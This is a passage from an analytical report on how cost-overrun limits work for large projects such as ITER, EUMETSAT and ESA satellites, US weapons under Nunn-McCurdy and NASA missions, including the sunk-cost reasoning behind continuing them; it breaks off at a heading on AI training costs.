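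The ITER Agreement can't make Congress appropriate money, so the senators could threaten to end American payments several years before the country could legally withdraw. The threat probably added to the pressure on ITER to reform its management, but the 2013 management assessment had already recommended most of the same changes, so it is hard to say how much of the reform was due to Congress.

In January 2017 the department set a baseline of 2.5 billion dollars for the American parts and payments needed for first plasma. It estimated the entire US contribution to construction at 4.7 billion to 6.5 billion dollars. Both figures were tied to the 2016 schedule, which ITER has since abandoned, so they are a poor guide to what the United States will eventually pay.

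### When one member pays less than the plan needs

Suppose a new ITER baseline requires 1,100 million euros in one year. Europe owes 500 million and each of the other six members owes 100 million. If the parliament of one of the six approves only 60 million, the gap is 40 million, less than 4% of the total.

The member can pay less cash to the ITER Organization, which then has to postpone some of its own work. Or the member can make its parts more slowly. The other members can't easily make up the difference, because changing the shares requires everyone's consent and their own budgets have ceilings too.

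The loss from a late delivery depends on the part. ITER can wait for a spare pump, but if a missing magnet stops assembly for a year, it still has to pay its staff. Staff costs were 190 million euros in 2024, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). At that rate, Europe would pay about 86 million for the lost year, and the member that caused the delay only about 17 million. That member would still owe the 40 million, but the delay would have cost almost five times as much, and the other members would have paid most of it.

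Managers can usually avoid a complete stop by doing other work first, so the real loss would be smaller. But a delay to one part can affect other members, who may have to store finished components or extend contracts. A finance ministry that sees the schedule slipping may decide to delay its own payments too.

There is good evidence that members' budgets have shaped ITER's plans. For example, managers rewrote the 2016 schedule to fit what members could pay. In late 2017, after the American cuts, Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general, warned that the cuts could delay the project.

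France has also paid late. It reduced its contribution for 2024 from 126.6 million to 60 million euros. It made up 5 million in 2025, and Fusion for Energy's 2026 budget included another 20.5 million, which leaves about 41 million to pay by the end of 2027. Unlike the EU with the cuts to its contribution, France has committed in writing to make up the shortfall, and it isn't clear that the shortfall has delayed any part.

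The clearest case is the 2026 cash shortage, which led ITER to postpone work just as the new plan required more money. In 2024, the seven members together paid the ITER Organization 386 million euros in cash. For 2026, Fusion for Energy committed 430 million euros for Europe's share alone.

It is harder to show that budget limits have delayed the whole machine. The defective components would have required years of repairs even if every member had paid in full, and most of the work postponed in 2026 may not affect when research starts. The members' ceilings have constrained ITER's annual spending more than the ITER Council has. They have done much less to limit its final cost, and can increase it when they force managers to postpone necessary work.

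## What has happened when other projects crossed their overrun limits?

EUMETSAT and ESA have fixed overrun thresholds, unlike ITER, and US law sets similar ones for weapons and spacecraft. Most of the projects below continued after crossing a limit, usually with more money and a later finishing date.

| Project | Limit | Increase | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacelab, ESA, 1970s | 20% | About 40% | Under construction | Italy paid very little of the excess, and the others finished it |
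| EUMETSAT's first polar satellites, 2017 | 10% | 16.5% | Two of three in orbit | Every state approved, after 26 months |
| Meteosat Third Generation, 2023 | 10% | 19.5% | One of six in orbit | Vote postponed until at least 2027 |
| EUMETSAT's second polar system, 2023 | 10% | 15.1% | None in orbit | Vote postponed until at least 2027 |
| James Webb Space Telescope, 2011 | 30% | More than 100% | Much of the hardware built | Continued with a new baseline |
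| Sentinel nuclear missile, 2024 | 25% | 37%, then 81% | Engineering development | Continued with a revised design |
| VIPER Moon rover, 2024 | 30% | About 40% | Rover assembled | Cancelled, then revived |

### EUMETSAT postpones a vote

In 2023 EUMETSAT was building two new generations of weather satellites. The six satellites of Meteosat Third Generation (MTG) each stay above one point on the equator, while those of the second-generation polar system (EPS-SG) orbit over the poles. Each programme has a single financial envelope that covers building the satellites and operating them for about two decades.

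That November the council agreed that neither envelope would be enough. MTG needed about 463 million euros on top of its original 2,369 million, at 2008 prices, and EPS-SG about 502 million on top of 3,323 million, at 2012 prices. According to EUMETSAT's *Résolution sur la prolongation de l’autorisation de procéder aux activités* (2023), the extra money was to cover development problems, late launches and underestimated operating costs. Each increase exceeded 10% of the original envelope, so it required the vote of every member state.

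The council postponed that vote until 2027 or 2028 at the earliest, when the states would know the full development costs and have some experience of running the first two satellites in orbit.

It could wait because the programmes still had money. EUMETSAT can finish building the satellites with funds meant for operating them later, which leaves the last years of operation unfunded. In 2020 the council had already let the director-general move up to 90 million euros, at 2008 prices, from MTG's operations to its development, which EUMETSAT described as borrowing from the operations budget. From 2023 the director-general had to report each overrun every year, both in money and in years of operation that the envelope would not cover.

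The resolutions don't give that number, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The council expected to operate MTG for 4.4 years longer than planned, at an extra cost of 181 million euros, or about 41 million a year. If ordinary years cost about the same, the overrun of 463 million equals the cost of about 11 years of operation. The same calculation for EPS-SG gives about 11 years. The original plans were to operate the systems for 20 and 21 years, so about half of that time had no funding.

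There are good arguments for waiting. The council thought it could not yet determine the final cost, and a vote in 2023 might have led to a second vote a few years later. It had also told the governments that they would need to pay more. But by 2028 the governments will have paid for most of the development, so a state that votes no will mainly be refusing to operate satellites it has already bought.

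The council's resolutions for 2024 and 2025 did not change either envelope. In July 2026 it approved a new phase of work for the centres that turn satellite data into weather products, but EUMETSAT announced no vote on the two overruns.

Meanwhile, the states gave EPS-Sterna final approval in January 2026. It will cost 858.5 million euros at 2024 prices, equal to 21% of the EPS-SG envelope. EUMETSAT (2026) described it as an expansion of EPS-SG, but it is not an overrun because it pays for 20 additional small satellites from a separate envelope.

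### Is MTG's overrun 4% or 30%?

EUMETSAT published its 2023 figures at two sets of prices and listed the cost of the additional operating years separately, so the percentage overrun varies widely depending on how the figures are combined.

| What the percentage includes | MTG | EPS-SG |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun, at the programme's original prices | 19.5% | 15.1% |
| Overrun, at 2024 prices | 21.6% | 16.6% |
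| Overrun and added years, at original prices | 27.2% | 16.4% |
| Overrun and added years, at 2024 prices | 30.1% | 18.1% |
| Rise in cost per year of operation, at original prices | 4% | 11% |

To convert MTG's costs from 2008 to 2024 prices, EUMETSAT multiplied the envelope by 1.29 and the extra money by 1.43, so the overrun is a larger percentage of the envelope at 2024 prices. EUMETSAT probably used different factors because it had already spent much of the envelope when prices were lower, while all the extra spending was still to come. Under a 20% threshold like ESA's, MTG would be just below the limit at 2008 prices and above it at 2024 prices.

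The added years are different because the states get extra service for the extra money. EUMETSAT was spacing out its programmes, which would keep the MTG satellites in use for 24.4 years instead of 20. The total cost would rise by 27%, but the cost per year of service would rise by only 4%.

The cost per year shows whether the satellites are still good value, and the council asked for updated annual costs to support the future vote. But governments have to pay the total, and a longer service life doesn't give them more money in the 2020s. If the limit applied to the cost per year, managers could offset a large development overrun by promising to operate the satellites for longer.

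### A 10% increase, then a unanimous vote

EUMETSAT's first polar programme, EPS, reached the limit twice. In 2009 the council raised the programme's envelope from 1,464 million to 1,610.4 million euros, at 1994 prices. The increase was exactly 10%, the most the council could approve without unanimity, so it may have chosen the sum to fit the limit.

In December 2017 the managers asked for another 94.6 million. The satellites were lasting longer than expected, and the money would keep them running until about 2027 instead of 2020. The request was 5.9% of the 2009 envelope, but the two increases together came to 16.5% of the original envelope. Because the convention measures overruns from the original, the council needed a unanimous vote. If the 2009 decision had reset the baseline for the limit, an ordinary vote would have been enough.

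At the same meeting, the council opened a second vote, on 64.2 million euros (at 1992 prices) for the older Meteosat satellites. Those satellites had to last longer partly because the launch of their successor, MTG, had been delayed by more than four years. MTG's own overrun of 19.5% does not include what its delay added to the cost of the older programme.

Both votes took until February 2020. By June 2019, 29 of the 30 states had firmly approved the EPS increase, and Portugal had voted yes but still needed its government's confirmation. According to EUMETSAT's *Council Resolutions and Declarations* (2020), the council let the director-general commit money for operations up to the end of 2024 without waiting for that confirmation, because Portugal had already authorised its contributions until then.

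The council has since used similar arrangements to start new work. In 2023 it let early work on two programmes continue while Bulgaria, Denmark and Portugal had yet to approve the money. In November 2025 it agreed that EPS-Sterna could use its full envelope once states providing 90% of the funding had committed unconditionally. Under EUMETSAT's *Resolution on the Authorisation to Proceed with the EPS-Sterna Programme* (2025), states that had not done so owed nothing until they completed their national procedures.

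In all these cases the council expected the missing states to approve, and most of those states only needed more time. The arrangements show that EUMETSAT can cope with slow parliaments, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if a government firmly refused to pay.

### Who pays when an ESA programme passes 20%?

Spacelab was a laboratory that ESA built to fly in the cargo bay of the American space shuttle. It had a 20% overrun limit similar to the one in ESA's convention, but cost about 40% more than its original envelope. Italy was the second-largest contributor after West Germany, with a share of about 18%. Italy stayed in the programme but paid only about 1% of the costs above the limit.

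If the original envelope had been 1,000 million, the costs above the 20% limit would have been 200 million. Italy would normally have paid 36 million of that. At 1% it would have paid 2 million, and the other states would have had to cover the remaining 34 million. This arrangement raised the other states' bills for the costs above the limit by about a fifth. They paid the extra amount, and Spacelab first flew in 1983.

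The limit therefore let Italy reduce its payments without leaving. This also suited the other states, because they kept Italy's contribution to the first 120% of the cost and Italian companies could continue their work.

In 2022 seven states made a similar arrangement in advance for a programme supporting the last launches of the Ariane 5 rocket. This programme was separate from the rocket's original development. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at CM22* (2022) lists the most each state would pay towards the programme's overrun, at 2019 prices. Germany's ceiling was 12.8 million euros and France's 9.6 million. Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland accepted 9.4 million between them, bringing the total for all seven to 31.9 million.

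ESA did not list the programme's total cost alongside these ceilings, so it is unclear whether the overrun was close to 20%. Unlike a right to leave, the ceilings let each government help finish the programme while knowing the most it would have to pay. Governments also had little to gain by leaving in 2022, because the rocket made its last flight in July 2023.

It is often hard to tell from ESA's published figures whether a programme has crossed the limit. In November 2025 eight states added 311 million euros, at 2017 prices, to the first stage of a programme for the transition to Ariane 6. France provided almost two-thirds of the money. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) calls such payments "complementary" and doesn't separate higher costs from additional work.

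States can also take money out of a programme without using the 20% rule. By 2022 Britain had committed 177.6 million euros, at 2019 prices, to a climate satellite called TRUTHS, almost 90% of the total states had promised. In 2025 it moved 77.8 million of this to other Earth observation programmes. ESA's tables don't include a reason, and there is no sign that TRUTHS had exceeded its cost limit. The participating states have to approve such transfers where necessary, so a government that wants to spend less on a programme can negotiate a reduction instead of waiting for an overrun.

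At the 2025 meeting, ESA also applied a 20% limit to programmes that were offered more money than their envelopes. If states offered up to 20% extra, the envelope rose automatically to match. Offers to two programmes exceeded that limit and needed a separate decision.

### American weapons and the threat of cancellation

The best-known national rule is the Nunn-McCurdy law, which the US Congress first passed in 1982. It sets two cost-overrun limits for the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes.

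| Type of breach | Above the current baseline | Above the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

After a significant breach, the Pentagon must notify Congress and explain the increase. After a critical breach, the programme must end unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. The secretary must also certify that the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control further costs. Pentagon cost analysts from outside the programme must examine the estimate.

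At first the law measured overruns only from the current baseline, which the Pentagon could raise. In 2006 Congress added the limits measured from the original baseline, and in 2009 it added the presumption of cancellation.

The percentages apply to the cost per unit, which can rise even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the Pentagon plans to spend $4 billion on developing an aircraft and $6 billion on building 100 of them. Including development, each costs $100 million. If it then orders only 50, production may cost $3 billion, but development still costs $4 billion. The cost per aircraft rises to $140 million, a critical breach of 40%, although the whole programme costs $3 billion less. The US Navy's Zumwalt destroyer similarly had a critical breach in 2010 after the Navy cut its order from ten ships to three.

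In 2011 the Government Accountability Office counted 74 breaches since 1997 in 47 programmes, many of which had breached the limits more than once. Few breaches ended in cancellation. In 2001 the Pentagon cancelled a Navy missile defence system because it could not certify the programme. It cancelled an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009, both after critical breaches. The presidential helicopter had already cost about $3 billion, and its expected total cost had roughly doubled to $13 billion.

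These cancellations can't all be credited to the law. The presidential helicopter, for example, was an obvious target for a new administration looking for savings. But the law required the Pentagon to justify each programme when it might otherwise have only asked for more money.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since the 1970s. In January 2024 the Air Force reported that the cost per missile, including development and construction, had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to about $162 million. The programme was still in engineering development, less than four years after the Pentagon had approved that phase.

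The review that followed found a much larger overrun. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81% more than the $77.7 billion it had expected in 2020. Most of the increase came from the silos, launch centres and communications network, not from the missile. Without changes to the design, the cost would have been closer to $160 billion.

William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified that Sentinel was essential and that no cheaper alternative would meet the military's needs. He also withdrew the 2020 approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme, which would delay it by several years.

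The law led to a more realistic estimate within six months and to simpler launch facilities, but it did not end the project. Critics could fairly object that the Pentagon was judging one of its own priorities and was unlikely to decide that it could do without new land-based nuclear missiles. Congress could still have refused the money, but it kept funding the programme.

### NASA's 15% and 30% rules

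NASA's limits come from a 2005 law and cover projects that cost more than $250 million over their lifetime. If a project's development cost is likely to exceed its baseline by 15%, or an important milestone is at least six months late, NASA must report to Congress and analyse the alternatives. If the increase is more than 30% and Congress doesn't authorise the project to continue, NASA must stop spending on it after 18 months, except to close it down.

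Unlike the Pentagon, NASA can't save a project by certifying it. Congress has to authorise the project, but it can do so by funding it in an ordinary budget law after receiving NASA's report. NASA then sets a new baseline. A popular project can therefore pass the 30% limit without a separate vote on whether to continue it.

The James Webb Space Telescope is the largest project to have gone through this process. NASA's 2009 baseline set its lifetime cost at $4.96 billion and its launch for 2014. In 2010 an independent panel concluded that it would cost at least $6.5 billion. The panel blamed poor budgeting and management more than technical problems, and found that the original budget had left out known costs.

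In July 2011 a committee of the House of Representatives proposed cancelling the James Webb Space Telescope, on which NASA had spent about $3 billion. NASA drew up a new baseline of $8.8 billion, with a launch in 2018, that more than doubled its estimate of the development cost. Congress agreed to continue the project but capped spending before launch at $8 billion.

The project broke that cap too. In 2018, after mistakes by workers and problems with testing, NASA raised the lifetime cost to $9.7 billion, which was 9% above the 2011 baseline and 95% above the original one. Congress raised the cap in early 2019, and the telescope launched in December 2021.

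Webb's scientific success makes those decisions easy to defend in hindsight, but the 30% rule did not keep the cost down, and NASA had to take much of the extra money from its other work. The 2011 cap was probably more useful, because it covered a plan with a realistic reserve and Congress had to change the law when NASA exceeded it.

NASA, by contrast, cancelled VIPER, a mission to send a rover to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. Its expected cost had risen from $434 million to $610 million by July 2024, and the overrun triggered a review of whether to cancel it. Although NASA had already spent about $450 million and assembled the rover, it expected to save at least $84 million by cancelling.

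The decision caused an outcry among scientists, and NASA looked for a partner that could fly the finished rover. In September 2025 it chose Blue Origin to take VIPER to the Moon, under a contract worth up to $190 million. The review had ended only one version of the project, and the later contract could cost more than NASA had hoped to save.

### Have the American rules reduced overruns?

There is no strong evidence that overrun limits have reduced cost growth in US weapons programmes. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (2007), a RAND study by Obaid Younossi and colleagues, compared programmes from several decades and found that growth in development costs had stayed high, without significant improvement. The study covered many reforms besides Nunn-McCurdy, the law that sets the limits, and overruns might have been worse without it.

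The results after 2009 look better. In 2016 the Pentagon reported that cost growth on its major contracts had fallen to its lowest level in about 30 years. The fall followed the stricter Nunn-McCurdy rule, but the rule's effect is hard to isolate because Congress had changed other parts of weapons buying in the same law, and tighter budgets had left less money for ambitious new programmes.

Counting breaches doesn't settle the question either. A manager who cuts an unnecessary feature to stay below 15% has done what Congress wanted, but the statistics don't record it. A manager who asks for an inflated baseline at the start will also avoid a breach. Researchers would need to know what each programme would have cost without the rule, and they have no obvious group of similar programmes to use for comparison.

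There is better evidence that the rules produce information. Sentinel's review found an overrun more than twice as large as the one that triggered it. An outside review also gave Congress a more realistic price for Webb, although that review resulted from a senator's request rather than the 30% rule.

### Would these rules work between governments?

States could adopt some of the rules the Pentagon has to follow with few changes. They could measure overruns from both the original and the current baseline, and have analysts outside the project check each new estimate. Measuring cost per unit would be less useful, since most international projects build only one machine or a few satellites.

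The presumption of cancellation is harder to copy. In the United States, one official can save a weapon by certifying it, and one legislature decides whether to pay. If 30 governments had to agree unanimously before a project could continue, a single state could end it by doing nothing, even if that state supported the project and its parliament was just slow. EUMETSAT's 2017 increases took 26 months to approve, so under an 18-month deadline like NASA's, the money would have stopped before the last vote.

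States could avoid this by letting a large majority decide to continue the project. The outvoted governments would then need some protection, such as a ceiling on their payments like the ones for Ariane 5.

An international council would also find it difficult to judge whether a project deserves the money more than the alternatives. The defence secretary can compare Sentinel with other weapons because the same department pays for all of them. But Germany might otherwise spend its share of an international project's cost on railways, and Portugal might spend its share on hospitals. The council can't make those comparisons for all the governments, although each government can make its own.

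The American rules also give foreign partners no vote. ESA and Canada supplied instruments for Webb, and ESA also provided its launch rocket. If Congress had cancelled the telescope in 2011, their work would have lost its main purpose. The United States could decide alone because it was paying for most of the project. At EUMETSAT, where Germany's share was just under 20% in 2010, no member could finish or end a programme by itself.

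## When can crossing a limit still change what a project does?

Crossing a limit can change a project only if the states still have a better option than finishing it as planned. Money they have already spent doesn't affect that comparison, because they can't recover it by stopping. They should continue if V > R − S, where V is the value of the finished project, R is the remaining cost and S is the cost of stopping. The cost of stopping includes cancellation charges, redundancy pay and dismantling, minus anything the states can sell or reuse.

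NASA's cancelled Moon rover, VIPER, is a simple case. NASA expected stopping to save at least $84 million, which is R − S. If that figure was accurate, finishing made sense as long as the mission was worth more than $84 million, whatever NASA had already spent.

### The same overrun at different dates

Suppose a facility is worth 1,200 million euros to the states that will use it. They approve it at 1,000 million, but it will cost 1,500 million. Assume for now that stopping costs nothing.

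| Spent when the true cost emerges | Still to pay | Loss from stopping | Loss from finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 1,300 million | 200 million | 300 million | Stop |
| 300 million | 1,200 million | 300 million | 300 million | Equal |
| 600 million | 900 million | 600 million | 300 million | Finish |

Once the states have spent 600 million, they should finish the project, even though they should never have begun it. The overrun is 50% in every row, so they can't use the percentage to decide what to do, and the date of the estimate matters more.

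Contracts can bring the break-even point forward. If the states have spent 200 million but would owe contractors 150 million in cancellation charges, stopping saves only 1,150 million. The facility is worth more than that, so the contracts have made continuing the better choice, even though the states have spent less than a seventh of the true cost.

Managers may also raise the estimate in stages. Suppose they report a total cost of 1,150 million after spending 200 million, 1,350 million after 500 million and 1,500 million after 800 million. The remaining cost is 950 million at the first report, 850 million at the second and 700 million at the third. Continuing looks right each time because the remaining cost is less than the 1,200 million the project is worth, but the states end up paying 1,500 million. A 20% limit would apply only from the second report. By then, finishing would be right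 even at the true cost, because only 1,000 million of it would remain to be spent.

A percentage also doesn't reflect what the project is worth. An overrun of 20% uses up this facility's entire margin, but if the facility were worth 3,000 million, it would still be a good investment at 1,500 million. Governments rarely agree on the value of research in money. With a limit, they don't have to settle that value in advance, but they have to consider it if the limit is crossed. The American law on weapons costs was intended to work this way. Its co-author Dave McCurdy, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, assumed that the prospect of a bad reaction would force officials to consider whether a programme was worth continuing at its new cost.

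Crossing a limit late can still lead states to make a project smaller. Suppose 300 million of the last 900 million would pay for a second experimental hall that adds only 200 million of value. The states should finish the facility without the hall. But options like this also disappear as work proceeds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) that nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to restructure a programme.

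### Why states may continue when they should stop

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing a project because of what it has already cost. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had nearly finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last of the research budget finishing their plane. In a version where the company had not yet spent anything on such a plane, only 10 of 60 people said they would spend the same sum developing one.

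*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) repeated the task with Jev, an AI decision model. Jev rejected the investment every time, but the average probability it gave to investing rose from 1% to 6% or 7% when the company had already spent money. This effect was much weaker than in people.

Psychologists have offered several explanations for this behaviour. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists past spending, the belief that a project is nearly complete and a feeling of personal responsibility for starting it. All three could affect a council whose delegates approved the project and hear regular reports on how much is finished. Delegates could guard against these effects by asking for the remaining cost separately and bringing in reviewers who had no part in the original decision.

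But it is easy to accuse governments of the sunk-cost fallacy unfairly. When Congress decided to continue the James Webb Space Telescope in 2011, NASA had spent about $3 billion of a new total of $8.8 billion. A legislator who thought the telescope was worth $7 billion, less than its total cost, would still have been right to vote for it, because finishing it would cost about $5.8 billion more.

### How often would projects reach 10%, 20% or 50%?

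The best-known figures on overruns come from the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues. In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), Oxford Global Projects used an expanded version of Flyvbjerg's database to advise the British transport ministry. It compared each project's final cost with the estimate in its full business case, at constant prices. The last three columns below are inferred from the report's medians, 80th percentiles and overall frequency of overruns.

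| Type | Projects | Median overrun | 80th percentile | Above 10% | Above 20% | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 60% | Over half | Just under half | Over a fifth |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 47% | Over half | Under half | Under a fifth |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 62% | Over half | About half | Over a fifth |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 84% | Over half | Under half | Over a fifth |
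| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 50% | Under half | Under half | About a fifth |

Most construction projects would therefore cross a 10% limit, so crossing it would be more like a routine second approval than a warning. Up to half would cross a 20% limit, and roughly one in five would cross a 50% limit.

These estimates exclude contingency. If the approved cost includes a 10% reserve, a project has to exceed its basic estimate by 32% before it crosses a 20% limit, so fewer projects would cross it. But a first-of-its-kind fusion machine is probably riskier than a railway.

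The average overrun is often well above the median because a few projects overrun by far more than the rest. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues studied 4,677 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022). The median project finished on budget, but the average final cost was 1.8 times the estimate. Large overruns followed a power law, in which extreme results are much more common than under a bell curve. By their formula, about 41% of projects that reach twice their estimated cost exceed four times the estimate, and about 41% of those exceed eight times.

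*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison of 23 project types, found IT to be the riskiest. According to Percival's summary, only 18% of IT projects exceeded their budgets by more than 50%, but those that did overran by an average of 453%.

If costs behave like this, delegates should trust the next estimate less after a project crosses a limit. A council that accepts a 60% increase and assumes costs won't rise again may be making its most expensive mistake. The 2022 study can't show how often a limit would have led to cancellation, because it left out cancelled projects.

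### Are low estimates mistakes or lies?

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns mainly to optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately give low estimates to win approval. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reported that 86% of the transport projects in its data exceeded their budgets.

Flyvbjerg's group was answering Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), who rejected both its methods and its explanation in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. The two sides disagreed partly about the baseline. The critics preferred to measure overruns from the budget at the time of contracting, which usually gives a smaller figure. Flyvbjerg's group replied that this shows how well contractors perform, whereas measuring from the budget at the decision to build shows whether the decision-makers were well informed. The earlier baseline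 is more useful to states that want to know whether they approved the right project.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) make a better case against the charge of lying in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. They showed that overruns can result from how governments choose projects, even if the estimates are honest and correct on average. Suppose four equally useful projects will each cost 1,000 million euros, and engineers estimate them at 850, 950, 1,050 and 1,150 million. A government with money for two picks the two with the lowest estimates, which then overrun by 18% and 5%.

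A pattern of overruns is consistent with deception but doesn't prove it. Governments can correct for the average overrun by adding a standard percentage to every estimate, but Jonas Eliasson points out in a study of Swedish transport that this would not help them choose better projects.

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 investments through successive Swedish national plans. Projects that moved from early to late planning between two plans became 28% more expensive on average, while costs rose by only 7% from the final go-ahead to completion. A limit measured from the go-ahead would have missed most of the increase. Sweden has three decision points before construction, but the government very rarely cancels a project after including it in the plan. According to Eliasson, this gives a project's supporters a reason to underestimate its cost, because they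 know the first approval is effectively final.

### Which baseline should the limit use?

If each new baseline resets the limit, a project can become far more expensive without crossing it. Suppose a project approved at 1,000 million euros has three cost increases of 18%, and the council rebaselines it each time.

| Increase | New cost | Above the previous baseline | Above the original baseline |
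|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,180 million | 18% | 18% |
| Second | 1,392 million | 18% | 39% |
| Third | 1,643 million | 18% | 64% |

The project's second increase takes it past a 20% limit if the limit is measured from the original baseline, but not if it is measured from the latest one, which the project never exceeds by 20%. Under ESA's rule, which allows one reset, a programme's cost could rise by 20% before the reset and by 20% afterwards, or 44% in total, without giving any state the right to leave.

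The Pentagon has used resets much more freely. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) found that 49 of 81 weapons programmes had changed their baseline more than once. The F/A-22 fighter programme had changed its baseline 14 times. The Pentagon reported that the cost per aircraft had fallen by 0.33% since the latest reset, four months earlier, but it had risen by 72% since the original baseline, almost 12 years earlier.

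Congress later added limits measured from the original baseline. But *Resetting the Baseline*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the same fighter, renamed the F-22A, cost over 50% more than its original baseline and still didn't count as a breach, because Congress had changed the reporting rules.

Measuring only from the original baseline also has a drawback, because a project that is 39% over has permanently crossed a 20% limit, and every small increase could reopen the argument. States could avoid this by setting further limits at 40%, 60% and so on, all measured from the first approval. Managers would have a current baseline to work with, and the states would still see the total increase.

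### What counts towards the limit?

Managers can also stay below a limit by leaving costs out. The LHC's overrun was 18% or 33%, depending on which items were included. In 2005 the US Air Force reported that the cost of each Global Hawk drone had risen by 18%. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) found that the report left out $400.6 million in known costs and that the actual increase was 31%, above the 25% limit for a critical breach.

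Other exclusions are easier to defend. The cost of each Comanche helicopter rose by 62%, but the Pentagon reported 18% because it excluded the effect of the Army's decision to cut its order. Managers can reasonably object to being blamed for a decision to buy fewer aircraft. However, without exclusions of this kind, 25 programmes would have reported breaches between 2001 and 2003 instead of 17, and 19 would have needed certification instead of 10.

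When states approve a project, they can limit these arguments by listing which accounts count toward the limit. If managers later want to exclude a cost, they should have to report the overrun both with and without it.

### Who makes the estimate, and when?

If the limit depends on the managers' own reports, the managers largely control when the states get to decide. Flyvbjerg's group writes that managers may hide bad news for as long as possible, so estimates "suddenly explode" when a project is well advanced. In the 1,500 million euro example, suppose spending runs at 25 million a month and managers learn the true cost after spending 200 million. If they keep quiet for just four months, stopping the project will no longer save any money.

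Late reporting doesn't always involve deception. GAO found that Congress learned of nine new weapons baselines an average of six months after the Pentagon had approved them, mainly because the Pentagon sent full reports only once a year.

States can reduce the problem by setting the date of an independent estimate in advance, ideally before they sign the largest contracts. There is some evidence that outside checks work. Eliasson cites research showing that Norway greatly reduced overruns by having outsiders check the initial estimates for infrastructure projects.

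Another method, reference class forecasting, starts from the results of similar past projects. By the British figures, a railway with a basic estimate of 1,000 million would need a reserve of 190 million for an even chance of staying within budget and 600 million for an 80% chance. But Oxford Global Projects recommends using at least 20 to 30 similar projects, and there have not been that many large colliders.

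A limit may also lead managers to ask for too much at the start. If they request 1,250 million instead of 1,000 million, a 20% limit rises from 1,200 million to 1,500 million, and a true cost between those two limits no longer exceeds it. But managers also have a reason to ask for less, because they compete for approval. States that value the facility at 1,200 million would reject it at 1,250 million.

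Whether managers have more incentive to underestimate costs or to pad them probably depends on whether they believe the states would ever stop the project. If they don't, a low estimate carries little risk. An early independent review makes a low estimate riskier, because it may reveal the overrun while stopping is still worthwhile. To discourage padding, the states can hold the contingency funds themselves and release them only when managers explain what they need them for.

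### What happens if nobody votes?

In most international projects, work continues until the states decide otherwise, as it did at EUMETSAT after the postponed votes and at ITER under its new working plan. A project spending 25 million euros a month would spend 650 million during a vote that took 26 months, like EUMETSAT's in 2017 to 2020. If it had already spent 200 million when the vote began, it would have spent 850 million by the end, and the result of the vote would already be settled.

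A rule that stops work automatically can do just as much damage late in a project. Once the states have spent 600 million, finishing the example facility is worth 300 million more than abandoning it, and they would lose that 300 million if one parliament was slow to vote.

The better default therefore depends on the stage of the project. Before the main construction contracts are signed, managers should have to stop if the states haven't approved the new cost by a deadline. Later, they could keep paying staff and existing contractors but sign no new contracts. CERN's budget freeze in 2002 was a milder version of this. A partial stop still costs money, so it also needs a deadline.

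### What does it cost to leave or refuse?

A right to leave can break up a coalition. Suppose five states share the example facility equally, and each expects to get 240 million euros of value from it. After they have spent 600 million, each has another 180 million to pay, so they all gain by finishing. If one leaves and owes nothing more, the other four must pay 225 million each, which is still worthwhile. If a second leaves, the remaining three must pay 300 million each, more than the 240 million each would get. They would then abandon the project, even though all five would have gained by finishing it together.

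A state might leave even though it would gain by staying, for example because it expects to read the published results without paying for them. An exit charge discourages this and helps the states that remain. If the two departing states each paid 90 million, half of what they would have owed by staying, the other three could just afford to finish. Under ESA's optional clause, a departing state pays its full share of the original envelope. That would bring in only 80 million from each, slightly too little for the others to finish.

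Earlier in the project, the same collapse may be the right outcome. When only 200 million has been spent, each state still has to pay 260 million for something worth 240 million, so they should all want to stop. This is a good argument for making it cheap to leave before construction and more expensive afterwards.

Vetoes also become more harmful as spending rises. When 200 million has been spent, a state that blocks the increase saves the others from a bad investment. At 600 million, the other four states would together gain 240 million by finishing, and a state with a veto can demand almost that much for its vote. At 1,000 million, they would gain 560 million. Eliasson describes similar bargaining in Sweden, where landowners and municipalities can demand favours once a project is effectively certain to go ahead.

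Such bargains take time, and the concessions can make the project more expensive, which weakens the defence that they only move money between governments. Defenders of unanimity can also argue that small states need protection from paying for other countries' ambitions. States could address this by requiring unanimity before construction and a large majority afterwards, with a cap on what an outvoted state has to pay.

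## What would count as a cost overrun in AI training?

A cost overrun is extra spending on the same scope. The LHC and ITER had engineering designs, so their members could at least argue about what was in scope. The scope of an AI model is harder to define. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which computers set by processing huge amounts of data in a long calculation called a training run. The developer can prolong a run, repeat it or follow it with a larger one. Each of these raises spending, but the increase isn't always an overrun.

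### What does a frontier model cost?

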